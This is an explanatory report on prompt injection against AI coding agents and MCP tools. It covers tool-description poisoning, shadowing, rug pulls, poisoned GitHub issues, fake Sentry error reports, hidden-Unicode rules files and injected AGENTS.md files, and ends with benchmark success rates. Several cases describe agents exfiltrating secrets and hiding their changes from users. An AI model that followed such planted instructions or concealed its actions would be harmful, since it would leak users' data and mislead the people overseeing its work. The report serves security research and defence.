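# Prompt injection through tools and the Model Context Protocol: tool poisoning and attacks on coding agents

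## How can the description of a tool hijack an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. It can read files, run commands, query a database or send messages, usually with the permissions of the person using it. Its next action depends on its context, which is all the text the model receives at that step: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier steps and a list of the available tools. Prompt injection means placing instructions in that text so that the model does what an attacker wants. The injection is "indirect" when the attacker puts the instructions in something the system will later read, rather than addressing the system directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model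 to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

Prompt injection can spoil an answer from a system that only writes text, but it can make an agent take a harmful action, such as copying a password file or redirecting an email. Tool poisoning is a form of indirect injection in which the attacker puts instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool is for. Invariant Labs, an agent security company, described the attack in April 2025, using examples from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

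### How a tool reaches the model

MCP has spread quickly, with close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits as of July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An AI application, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor, runs one MCP client for every MCP server it connects to, and each server offers tools. As Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, MCP servers are usually programs that people install on their own computers.

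The client first requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which formally specifies the parameters the tool accepts. The example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification is a weather tool with a one-line description and a single parameter, the location. The application then merges the tools from all its servers into one registry for the model, as the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes. When a user asks about the weather in New York, the model writes a request to call the weather tool with "New York" as the location. The client passes the request to the server, the server runs its code, and the result (72°F and partly cloudy) goes into the context, where the model can use it to reply or to make another call.

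The model never sees a tool's code. It chooses a tool and fills in the parameters using only the description and schema. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) note in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the description field has no limit on length or content, and that agent frameworks insert it into the context word for word. The same applies to parameter descriptions and tool results, so whoever writes a server writes part of what the model reads. Tool results can carry an attack even when the tool itself isn't malicious.

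### Why documentation works as a command

A tool description is supposed to influence the model. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers, calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, and advises developers to state when the model should and should not use each tool. Anthropic's software builds the tool definitions into the system prompt, the part of the context that normally holds the developer's instructions. An honest description may well contain sentences like "look up the customer number before calling this tool". A poisoned description has instructions in the same form and the same place, but they serve the attacker, and nothing in the format records whose interest an instruction serves.

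Older kinds of software can separate instructions from data more firmly. In a database, David C explains, a programmer can send the query and the user's input separately, and the database will then never execute the input, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent. It predicts what comes next in a sequence of text, and how well it distinguishes instructions from data depends on its training. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them on their behalf.

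Developers wrap text in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train the model to give each source a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well a model's internal activity reflects these tags. They trained classifiers to recognise from that activity which tag surrounded a passage, using the same passages under every tag so that the classifiers could not rely on wording. They then gave the model passages whose style contradicted their tag. The classifiers mostly identified text that sounded like a user's request as user text, even when it was tagged as tool output. Attackers can imitate that style even though they cannot forge the tag.

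Malicious instructions seem to work better in a tool's description than in its output. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, ran 98 attack cases against ten open-weight models. Models built for agent work carried out the malicious instruction 53.3% of the time when it was in a tool's description and 6.7% of the time when it was in a tool's output. For general-purpose models, the figures were 46.0% and 16.7%. Fifty cases tested descriptions and a separate 24 tested outputs, so some of the gap may come from the cases themselves, but descriptions were more effective in nine of the ten models. Instructions in the system message worked somewhat better than instructions on the tool side, which suggests that models treat a description as less authoritative than the developer's instructions but much more authoritative than returned data.

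Some descriptions steer a model without giving it any improper instructions. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit poisoning and gives an example involving two real products that both look up programming documentation. One product's description was full of phrases such as "highest quality" and had rules encouraging its use for any question about code. A model could choose that product even after the user had asked for the other. It is debatable whether this is an attack or just advertising, whereas Invariant's demonstrations were much more clearly attacks.

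### The addition tool

In its first experiment, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) connected Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, to a server offering one tool, which added two numbers. Besides the two numbers, the tool took a text parameter called "sidenote" that had no obvious purpose.

The description began with a truthful line about adding numbers. Below it, a block marked as important contained instructions for the model. The model was to read the file where Cursor keeps its MCP settings and put the contents in the sidenote, on the pretext that the tool would otherwise fail. It was to do the same with the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other machines and code repositories. Meanwhile, it was to explain to the user how addition works and not mention the files, on the grounds that this might upset the user.

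When the user asked for a sum, the agent followed the instructions in the tool's description. It could open both files because coding agents need file access for their ordinary work. It copied the contents into the sidenote and requested the call. The settings file alone was valuable to an attacker, since it often holds the credentials for other MCP servers or for whole automation platforms such as Zapier.

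A client sends every argument of a tool call to the server that provides the tool. Here the attacker owned that server, so the agent leaked the key by putting it in the spare parameter, without any suspicious upload. If the server is remote, the key leaves the user's computer as soon as the call goes through. On a local server, some code still has to send the key off the computer, and Willison's simplified version of the attack does this before returning the correct sum.

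Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed only a short summary with the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out the full input, so the user approved what looked like an addition without seeing the SSH key. To prevent exfiltration, the current Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users the inputs before a call, but does not require it. Showing the full input would not fully solve the problem, since Invariant points out that a description can also ask the model to encode the stolen text so that a reader would not recognise it. The experiment shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but Invariant published screenshots and no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would have worked.

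### Attacks by a tool that nobody calls

In Invariant's first experiment, the addition tool had to run for the secrets to reach the server, but in the second it did not need to run. The researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one that again offered only addition. In the addition tool's description, they claimed that, because of a technical problem with proxies, all emails had to go to one particular address, with the real recipient named in the body. They also asked the model not to trouble the user with this detail and warned that the application would crash if the model disobeyed.

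In an attack that Invariant Labs calls shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool that the user has good reason to trust. In one case, the user asked the agent to email a named person, and the agent sent the email to the attacker's address instead. It used the genuine email tool on the genuine server, and the only trace was in the arguments of the call.

This attack works despite an MCP design principle that should prevent it. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the application enforces this separation by giving each server its own client. In the email experiment, the separation held in that the malicious server exchanged no messages with the email server. But the application gave both servers' descriptions to the same model, so the malicious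 server's description could influence how the model used the email server. The email server itself had no flaw, so auditing it would have found nothing.

*Jumping the line*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, presents a malicious tool that claims to describe the user's workstation. The tool's description says that the computer runs an operating system almost identical to Linux, on which every command must begin with a certain prefix. The operating system is invented, and the prefix is a real command that makes the user's home directory readable and writable by every account on the machine. A false technical explanation and references to compliance rules make the requirement look official. The description also lists questions, such as how much disk space is free, for which the model must use the prefix even if it never calls the tool.

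When a user then asks about disk space, the model adds the prefix to the command and runs it through another, legitimate tool. Claude Desktop was among the applications that followed the instruction in Trail of Bits' tests. The firm named the technique "line jumping" because it takes effect before MCP's safeguards, which mostly apply when a tool is invoked and the application can ask for consent. The poisoned description enters the context earlier, when the client fetches the list of tools, and any approval request is for the legitimate tool. A careful user might still notice the odd prefix, but people tend to consult an assistant about things they do not know well, and many coding tools let them turn off approval for commands altogether.

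Experiments by Syed and Yasaei support the claim that a poisoned description can hijack an agent just by being in its context. In all 50 of their tool-poisoning cases, the poisoned tool never ran, and an attack counted as successful if the model called a different, legitimate tool with arguments the attacker had chosen. When they presented the poisoned description as catalogue text for a tool the model could not call, the success rate fell by roughly half, but about a quarter of the attempts still worked. Applications with many servers can reduce exposure by loading descriptions only when a task needs them, though this doesn't change what happens once a poisoned description is loaded.

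### Descriptions that change after approval

MCP lets a server change its tool descriptions after the user installs it, so reading every description beforehand doesn't fully protect the user. Some applications ask for approval when the user adds a server. A server can win that approval with a harmless description and then replace it with a malicious one, which Invariant calls a rug pull.

Legitimate services need to update their tools, so under the protocol a server should notify clients that have asked for such notices when its list of tools changes. The notice doesn't include the changes, so the client has to fetch the list again to see them. A malicious server has no reason to send the notice, and legitimate software has also failed to send it. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) found that in one version of MCP's own Python kit, modifying a tool updated the server's internal records but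 triggered no notice, so the new description reached the model without any warning to the client.

Invariant demonstrated a rug pull in April 2025 with a server that supplied a fact of the day. According to Willison, the server first gave its tool a harmless description, then replaced it with one about WhatsApp, which the agent could reach through a separate, legitimate server. The new description contained instructions to send outgoing messages to the attacker's number, append the user's earlier messages, and put a long run of blank space before the stolen text. Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, so the confirmation dialog showed a harmless greeting while the rest of the message was out of view to the right.

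In June 2026 Microsoft published a scenario that applies the same idea to a company's finance department. The scenario is an illustration and names no victim, but Microsoft writes that similar techniques had been used against enterprise agents during 2026. In the scenario, a team builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can access the company's list of approved suppliers, email, and a third-party MCP server that checks bank details against an outside database. A manager approves the server without a separate security review.

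In the first phase, poisoning, a developer pushes an update to the third-party server that changes the tool's description but not its name or user-facing summary. The new description includes, among what look like formatting notes, an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them, and attach the summary to each request as an extra parameter, supposedly to help detect fraud.

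Microsoft calls the second phase silent re-trust. The agent picks up the new description automatically. Unless the company requires a new approval for such changes, the earlier approval carries over, and the new text takes effect without anyone having agreed to it.

In the third phase, an analyst asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent also gathers the thirty invoices, which it can do because its queries run with the analyst's permissions, and sends the summary along with the bank details. In the fourth phase, exfiltration, the server returns a plausible confirmation and forwards the invoices to the attacker, while the analyst sees a normal answer.

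The extra parameter serves the same purpose as the sidenote in the addition tool. The scenario also shows why a company's controls might not raise an alert. The tool is on the approved list, the analyst is allowed to see the invoices, and the outgoing request goes to an address that the company has already cleared. Each of these checks is correct, but none of them tests whether a query about one supplier should involve thirty unpaid invoices.

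### Poisoned descriptions and malicious code

A malicious MCP server can also do harm through its code. A local server is a program on the user's computer, and depending on its permissions, it might read an SSH key directly, as conventional malware would, without involving the model. Its description could be accurate about everything except the theft.

The published code of Invariant's addition tool only returned the sum of two numbers, so anyone who inspected only the code would have found nothing wrong. The harmful part was English text in the tool's description, which took effect when a model read it. A person who looks for such text may not be able to see it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes descriptions that hide instructions with zero-width characters.

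Attackers have reasons to put malicious instructions in a tool's description rather than malicious code in the tool. According to Ye, Zhang and colleagues, the real attacks they analysed rarely involved malicious code, probably because malware detection has become good at finding it, while descriptions have no comparable checks. A description can also exploit access that the tool's code lacks. For example, the code of a remote calculator can't access the user's email account or a company's invoices, but the agent can, and a few sentences in the calculator's description can make the agent use that access for the attacker.

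## How can honest tools and project files turn a coding agent against its user?

A poisoned tool description only works if the user connects a tool that the attacker supplied. In spring 2025, two security firms showed that an attacker can instead use text that coding agents read in their ordinary work. Invariant Labs hijacked an agent with a bug report that an honest tool fetched. Pillar Security used a rules file, which gives a coding agent standing instructions for a project.

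### A bug report with instructions in it

GitHub, where many developers store and share code, keeps each project in a repository that its owner can make public or private. Anyone on GitHub can file an "issue" on a public repository, usually to report a bug. A pull request proposes a change to a project's files, and anyone can read one on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests on the user's behalf.

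Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account that the researchers had connected to Claude Desktop through the GitHub MCP server. The account had a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects and sensitive information about the user.

The attacker first filed an issue on the Pacman repository. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* reproduces the text, in which the attacker praised the project and regretted that its author was not better known. To fix this, the attacker asked the reader to go through the README file (the introductory page) of every repository the author had and add a chapter about the author to the README. The attacker also asked for the chapter to list all the other repositories the author was working on, and wrote, "The author does not care about privacy!"

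The attack took effect only when the owner asked the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the project's open issues. The agent fetched them, including the attacker's text, and followed the instructions it contained. Using the owner's permissions, it read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the Pacman repository containing what it had found. This included the owner's salary, their plan to move to South America, and details of private projects, one of them called Jupiter Star. The pull request was public, so the attacker could read it despite having no access to the private repositories.

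An attentive owner could have stopped the agent at one of Claude Desktop's default confirmation prompts, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even users who keep the prompts may not check them carefully. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes "confirmation fatigue", in which checking the details of every call becomes too much work for heavy users of agents.

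Invariant published a full log of the session but no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack could work on a leading model of the time, but not how reliably it works. The firm also reports that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors missed the attack, but does not name them. It sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in that finding.

Invariant calls this kind of attack a toxic agent flow, a harmful sequence of tool calls triggered by indirect prompt injection. Every tool in the sequence can be trustworthy. Reading a public issue, reading a private file and opening a pull request are all routine for a coding agent. The harm came from the order of the calls and the data the agent carried between them. Invariant found the problem with an automated analyser that looks for such sequences.

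### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a simpler test for whether an agent is open to this sort of theft. The agent is at risk if it has all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that get the agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

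In the GitHub exploit, the private repositories were the private data, the issue was the untrusted content, and the public pull request was the external channel. GitHub's MCP server provided all three by itself, whereas Willison had worried that people would create the trifecta by combining several servers, each harmless alone.

Channels for sending data out are also hard to eliminate. An agent can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's website, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text. When researchers found such leaks in chatbots and other finished products, the vendors usually closed the channel. Willison argues that no vendor can do this for users who assemble their own set of tools, as MCP encourages them to do.

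One contributor to *GitHub MCP exploited*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News about Invariant's report, proposed letting an agent have at most two parts of the trifecta in any session. An attacker cannot direct an agent that reads nothing the attacker could have written, and cannot steal private data through an agent that has none or has no way to send it out. The contributor added that this rule covers only data leaks. Many coding agents can also change code and run commands, which an attacker can use to do damage without stealing any data.

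### Was the access token to blame?

To act for a user on GitHub, the server needs an access token, a kind of password that also determines what its holder may do. Several people in the Hacker News discussion thought Invariant had merely shown what happens when someone gives an agent a token with too much access. One of them pointed out that GitHub lets users create a token for a single repository, and that the attack would have failed with such a token. Another asked why this counted as an exploit when the user had given the agent access to the private data.

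The second complaint is weak because the owner had authorised the agent to read private repositories for the owner's own purposes, and a stranger with no such authority used that access. The point about narrower tokens is harder to dismiss. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers behind the report, agreed in the Hacker News discussion that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but said that people want general agents they don't have to unlock one repository at a time, so they issue broad tokens and trust the model.

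In its report, Invariant blames the agent system as a whole. GitHub's server code had no bug, and Invariant argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Invariant recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need, but says fixed token permissions are often too rigid and make an agent less useful. It prefers to restrict the agent during a session based on what the agent has already done, and sells a product that does this.

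GitHub's documentation lends some support to both sides. *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that an older "classic" token can reach every repository its owner can, and recommends the newer "fine-grained" tokens, which users can limit to chosen repositories. However, a fine-grained token cannot cover several organisations at once, and developers cannot use one to contribute to public projects they are not members of, as people often do in open-source work. Some people in the discussion also admitted to giving up on the many permission settings and creating a token with access to everything.

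A token limited to the Pacman repository would have prevented the leak, even if the agent had followed every instruction in the issue, because the agent could not have used it to read the private repositories. The attacker could still have hijacked the agent, which might have used permission to write to the Pacman repository to propose a harmful change to the game. The token also would not have restricted the agent's other tools, so an attacker could instead have asked for files on the owner's computer or messages in an email account.

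If the token were limited to one private repository, the agent could still come across a malicious issue while working with private code, because fine-grained tokens always include read access to every public repository on GitHub. The agent could not use that token to post the private code in the attacker's public repository, but it might send the code out through another tool.

A narrow token is therefore worth having, and it would have stopped the attack Invariant demonstrated. The restriction becomes a problem when a task needs access to both private and public projects, for example when a developer wants an agent to copy a fix from a private project into a public one. Filtering what the agent publishes can't replace a narrow token. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began scanning MCP calls that involve public repositories for passwords and similar secrets, but acknowledged that this does not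 stop leaks of other data, such as a salary.

### Fake errors that make an agent run code

Invariant's demonstration made an agent publish information. In June 2026, the security firm Tenet Security used text from an honest tool to make agents run a program the attacker chose. Tenet calls the technique "agentjacking" in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026).

The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the browser sends Sentry a report using a key in the page's code. Anyone who opens that code can copy the key and use it to submit new reports, though not to read existing ones.

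An attacker copies the key and submits a fake error report. The report includes a "Resolution" section, formatted like Sentry's own advice, with a command to run. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, treats the command as part of the fix and runs it. In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded and started a harmless package. A malicious package would run with the developer's permissions and could steal cloud credentials or GitHub tokens.

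This attack takes the agent less far from its task than the one on GitHub. Running a diagnostic command is a normal response to an error, whereas publishing facts about a project's author has little to do with fixing a game. The agent also cannot check whether a report came from a real crash. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the code even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data.

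A coding agent that can run commands also needs only some untrusted text to complete the lethal trifecta, because the programs it starts on a developer's computer can usually read private files and connect to the internet.

Tenet's attack succeeded 85% of the time in tests with popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The firm also found 2,388 possible targets, organisations with keys that would accept a fake report, though some may not let an agent read their Sentry reports. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test package. Tenet's own wording is less clear. It describes more than 100 agents acting on fake errors "in controlled testing", and confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers.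 Either way, the attackers were researchers, and CPO Magazine reported that it was unclear whether anyone else had used the technique.

Sentry blocked one string of text from Tenet's demonstration but declined to attempt a deeper fix, which it called "technically not defensible". In a follow-up by Tenet that SecurityWeek covered in August 2026, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read the malicious report and presented Tenet's fake fix as its own recommendation. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code.

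### Rules files with invisible text

Bug reports and error logs are data, and developers can try to train a model to ignore instructions in them. Rules files are harder to treat with suspicion because their purpose is to instruct the agent. A team might use one to set its coding style, describe how a project fits together or require certain tests. Cursor reads these files from the .cursor/rules folder and adds them to the context so that developers don't have to repeat themselves. Developers often share rules files within a company or copy them from public collections.

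*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) described how an attacker could exploit this sharing. Karliner's employer, Pillar Security, named the attack the "rules file backdoor". The attacker writes a rules file that looks useful, hides extra instructions in it, and waits for a developer to add it to a project.

Attackers hide the text using invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. Some of these, such as zero-width joiners, affect how neighbouring characters combine, and others control the direction of text when a document mixes English with Arabic or Hebrew. Unicode also has a block of "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters but normally do not appear on screen, so an attacker can write whole sentences with them.

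The model receives every character in the file, including those the screen doesn't show to a human reviewer, and it can often work out what the hidden ones spell. At the time, GitHub's page for reviewing pull requests didn't show them either, so a reviewer could read every visible word of a proposed rules file and approve it without knowing what else it contained.

To demonstrate the attack, Pillar Security made a file that appeared to contain advice on writing good HTML, the language of web pages. A researcher then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page. The agent produced the page but added a line that loaded a script from a website the attacker controls. Such a script runs in the browser of everyone who visits the page, and the attacker can change it at any time without editing the page. Pillar Security also demonstrated the attack in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

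The hidden text presented the script as a security requirement, a pretext meant to get around the model's safety training. It also included an instruction not to mention the change, and the agent left the change out of its reply to the developer. Karliner writes that the attack leaves no trace in the chat history, but the script was visible in the code of the finished page. A developer who relied on the agent's account of its work would have had no reason to look there.

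A poisoned rules file keeps working after the first task. Once it is in a project's repository, it can influence the code that agents write for every member of the team. It can also spread to other projects, because a fork (a separate copy of a repository) usually includes the rules file. An attacker could put one in a template for new projects, post it on a developers' forum or submit it to a popular open-source project in a pull request.

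The agent in the demonstration needed only to read the rules file and write a web page, so limiting its access to private data would not have prevented the attack. The page's future visitors were most at risk. Karliner suggests that attackers could use the same method to make a program leak passwords or to weaken its encryption, but demonstrated only the script. Cursor and GitHub both initially replied that users were responsible for checking such material.

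### A software library that writes its own rules

Pillar Security's attack requires someone to accept a file from outside. In April 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that tests AI systems by attacking them, published a way around this step in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The researchers had a dependency (a library of outside code that a program uses) write AGENTS.md, a rules file that OpenAI's Codex and similar agents read.

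The test program only printed "Hello, World!", using a library that the researchers had made malicious. When the library ran during the build, it checked for a setting that indicated Codex was present. If it didn't find Codex, it did nothing unusual, which would make the attack harder to discover. If it did, it created an AGENTS.md file with instructions described as having "absolute authority" over anything the user asked for.

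The user asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". Codex instead followed the new file and made the program wait five minutes before doing anything. The modified code that NVIDIA published still has the old greeting, because the file also contained an order to ignore the user's request. Codex added a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the summary of the resulting pull request omitted it. The attacker's instructions had passed from the library to the coding agent, and then to the model that summarised the agent's work.

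The technique extends beyond Go, the programming language used in the test. Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* lists Python, Node.js, Ruby and Rust among the systems whose packages can run code during installation or building, so those packages could write the same file.

An attacker who controls a library can already run code without an agent. OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack did not significantly increase the existing risk and planned no changes. NVIDIA called that a fair assessment, and a malicious library could delay a program without an agent's help. But NVIDIA's library ran in an isolated environment where the agent had no internet access, and the pull request could carry the attacker's change out of that environment. If a developer accepted the request, the change would become part of the project's own code and would remain after someone removed the library. As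 with the web page, a developer who read the code would see the change.

Developers can ask an agent to check an unfamiliar library for security problems before they use it. In mid-2026, the AI Now Institute's "Friendly Fire" demonstration showed that a malicious library can turn this check into an attack on the developer's machine.

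## How often do the attacks work, and have they reached real victims?

Invariant Labs showed that tool poisoning could work but published no success rates. Other researchers have since run such attacks thousands of times, with average success rates from about 23% to 88%. These figures are hard to compare because the teams define success differently. Some count an attack as successful if the model requests the wrong action, while others check whether a stolen secret reached the attacker's server.

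### MCPTox, the first large benchmark

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) tested tool poisoning using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. It ran 1,348 test cases, written with the help of language models, on 20 model settings. The settings included some models twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

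The attacks followed three patterns. In the first, the poisoned tool imitates a common function, such as telling the time, and its description tells the model to read the user's SSH key first. In the second, the tool poses as a background security check, and its description requires the model to read the key before any file operation, even though the user never asked for the check. The third changes the details of a legitimate call, for example by replacing the recipient of an email, as in Invariant's shadowing attack. This third pattern had the highest success rate, at 46.7%, compared with 36.7% for the imitation tool and 26.7% for the fake security check. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed detail is harder for a model to notice because the model still calls the tool the user wanted.

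The wording of an attack also greatly affects how often it succeeds. The researchers took malicious instructions that an older benchmark had placed in tool outputs and moved them into tool descriptions. Against one small model, Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time. The older instructions were bare commands that didn't tell the model when or why to act. A low success rate can therefore be the result of a badly written attack rather than a robust model.

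MCPTox scored the tool call that the model requested and did not measure harm. An attack counted as a success if the model asked a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, the researchers counted a failure because they considered this less stealthy, although Invariant's addition tool obtained the SSH key through such a call.

### What happened when the tools really ran

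Shaikh and Montaruli went further and let the agents carry out their tool calls. They connected each agent to a benign server with five working tools and a malicious server with poisoned tools. They put a secret in a file the agent could read, set up a web server to stand in for the attacker's server, and gave the agent an ordinary request.

The experiment, run in July 2026, combined 45 attack scenarios with 18 models and 12 frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to connect a model to its tools. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, included as a baseline. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 gave a valid result, and the rest were errors or skipped runs. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the valid runs, or 22.9%. Each success falls into one of three groups, according to how far the attack got.

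| Strongest evidence of success | Runs | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request reached the server, but without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but no request reached the server | 1,371 | 14.9% |

Verified theft therefore occurred in 2.8% of valid runs, a much lower rate than 22.9%. But this is a minimum, because in 1,067 of the runs in the last row, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools only recorded the call and returned a canned reply, but a real attacker's tool could have passed on whatever it received. In another 290 runs, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing.

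The choice of model made the largest difference. Only 0.4% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 (2 of 465), compared with 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro (245 of 493). Claude Opus 4.8 had a 1.5% attack success rate and explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs, a much higher refusal rate than those in MCPTox. In 4 of the 10 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the prompt injection but still made the tool call the attacker wanted.

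Tool descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time. Instructions encoded in Unicode never succeeded in 209 runs, so the hidden text that worked in Pillar Security's rules file may be less effective in a tool description.

Frameworks added almost no protection. Attacks succeeded 23.4% to 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no code in any of them meant to check descriptions. Two others had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before the model saw them. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing call the attacker needed. Although the nine frameworks had similar pooled rates, their attack success rates against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points.

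The researchers also built a simple scanner that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most of the false alarms were descriptions that told the model to use a different tool for certain tasks. The scanner missed attacks that were phrased as policy, written in another language, or placed in a tool's results instead of its description.

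Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations in five disclosures, and the organisations rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library was supposed to pass on information unchanged. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that applications should guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. Microsoft, which makes AutoGen, and deepset, which makes Haystack, said they assume users trust the servers they connect to, although deepset agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

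The study has two limitations that could make the newer models look safer than they are. Every run began with a single user request, so the attacks could not build up over a long conversation. The scenarios also came from published techniques, so similar attacks may have appeared in a model's training data. Every model faced the same scenarios, and an attacker who adapted the wording to one model might succeed more often.

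### Why COPEX reports a much higher rate

In October 2026, *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues) reported a mean attack success rate of 64.4% across nine models. The most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a rate of 44.3%, about thirty times what Shaikh and Montaruli measured for Opus 4.8. The two versions may differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two studies tested.

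COPEX covers 25 types of attack on MCP systems. The researchers tested five versions of each, running every version three times per model. Many of the attacks have little to do with tool descriptions. One exploits bugs in the client software. Another, called rebinding, manipulates network addresses so that the client connects somewhere it should not. Both succeeded every time against every model, because they happen outside the model's input and a more cautious model could not stop them. In a third, a malicious server reports that a task succeeded while it secretly opens remote access to the computer.

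Opus 4.7 never followed malicious instructions in files or descriptions designed to change the user's parameters, but it failed every test of client bugs, rebinding and malicious code execution. An average over all these tests hides that difference. It measures how exposed an MCP system is to a particular list of attacks, and is a weak measure of whether the model can resist tool poisoning.

The label "tool poisoning" can also mislead, because COPEX uses it for tools that return fabricated validation results. Those attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time. Two other types are closer to Invariant's attack: descriptions that made the model call unnecessary tools first, which succeeded 51.9% of the time, and descriptions that altered the user's parameters, which succeeded 43.0% of the time. These rates are still about twice Shaikh and Montaruli's average, but COPEX counts an unnecessary call as a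 success, and such a call can do much less damage than a stolen secret.

Differences in scoring explain a smaller part of the gap. Birhan and colleagues used fixed checks of the logs to score ten attack types and a language model to judge the other fifteen. When they scored six attacks both ways, the success rate was 83.3% with the language model and 76.7% with the fixed checks.

They also tried scanning with a separate model that inspected the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies. Across eight attack types and four models, this cut the attacks' mean success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%, although the figures are rough because each version was run only once. Nearly all of the improvement came from attacks unlike Invariant's. For example, the success rate fell from 85% to zero for attacks in which a server changed its list of tools after connecting. It fell only from 75%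 to 70% for descriptions that demanded unnecessary calls, rose from 55% to 60% for those that altered parameters, and stayed at 100% for rebinding.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues concluded from MCPTox that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, including malicious ones. Their best evidence comes from the Qwen3 family, where turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at each of the four sizes tested. The evidence on size is weaker, since vulnerability fell from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one, rose at 32 billion, and fell again in the largest model.

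Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a similar argument in *When the Manual Lies*. They ran 32 attacks on eight models and checked the test machine for real effects, such as new files. GPT-4o carried out almost every attack, and Qwen3 32B had the lowest rate, at 72.3%. The agents also completed the user's own request nearly every time, so a user would have little reason to suspect an attack. The models in both studies are now old.

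More recent tests by Shaikh and Montaruli found no consistent relationship between a model's age and its vulnerability. Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 12.5% for the older Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for the older Sonnet 4.5. For Mistral's models, the success rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think that each company's investment in safety training matters more than a model's size or age. Their results fit this explanation, but they could not examine the training itself.

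A model needs some ability to carry out a multi-step attack. In COPEX, the two smallest models never made the unnecessary calls requested in the poisoned descriptions, whereas the other seven did so in 40% to 80% of runs. But the two smallest models resisted attacks less well than Opus 4.7 overall, so being less capable did not protect them in general. It seems that greater ability makes more attacks possible, and that training can then teach a model to refuse them.

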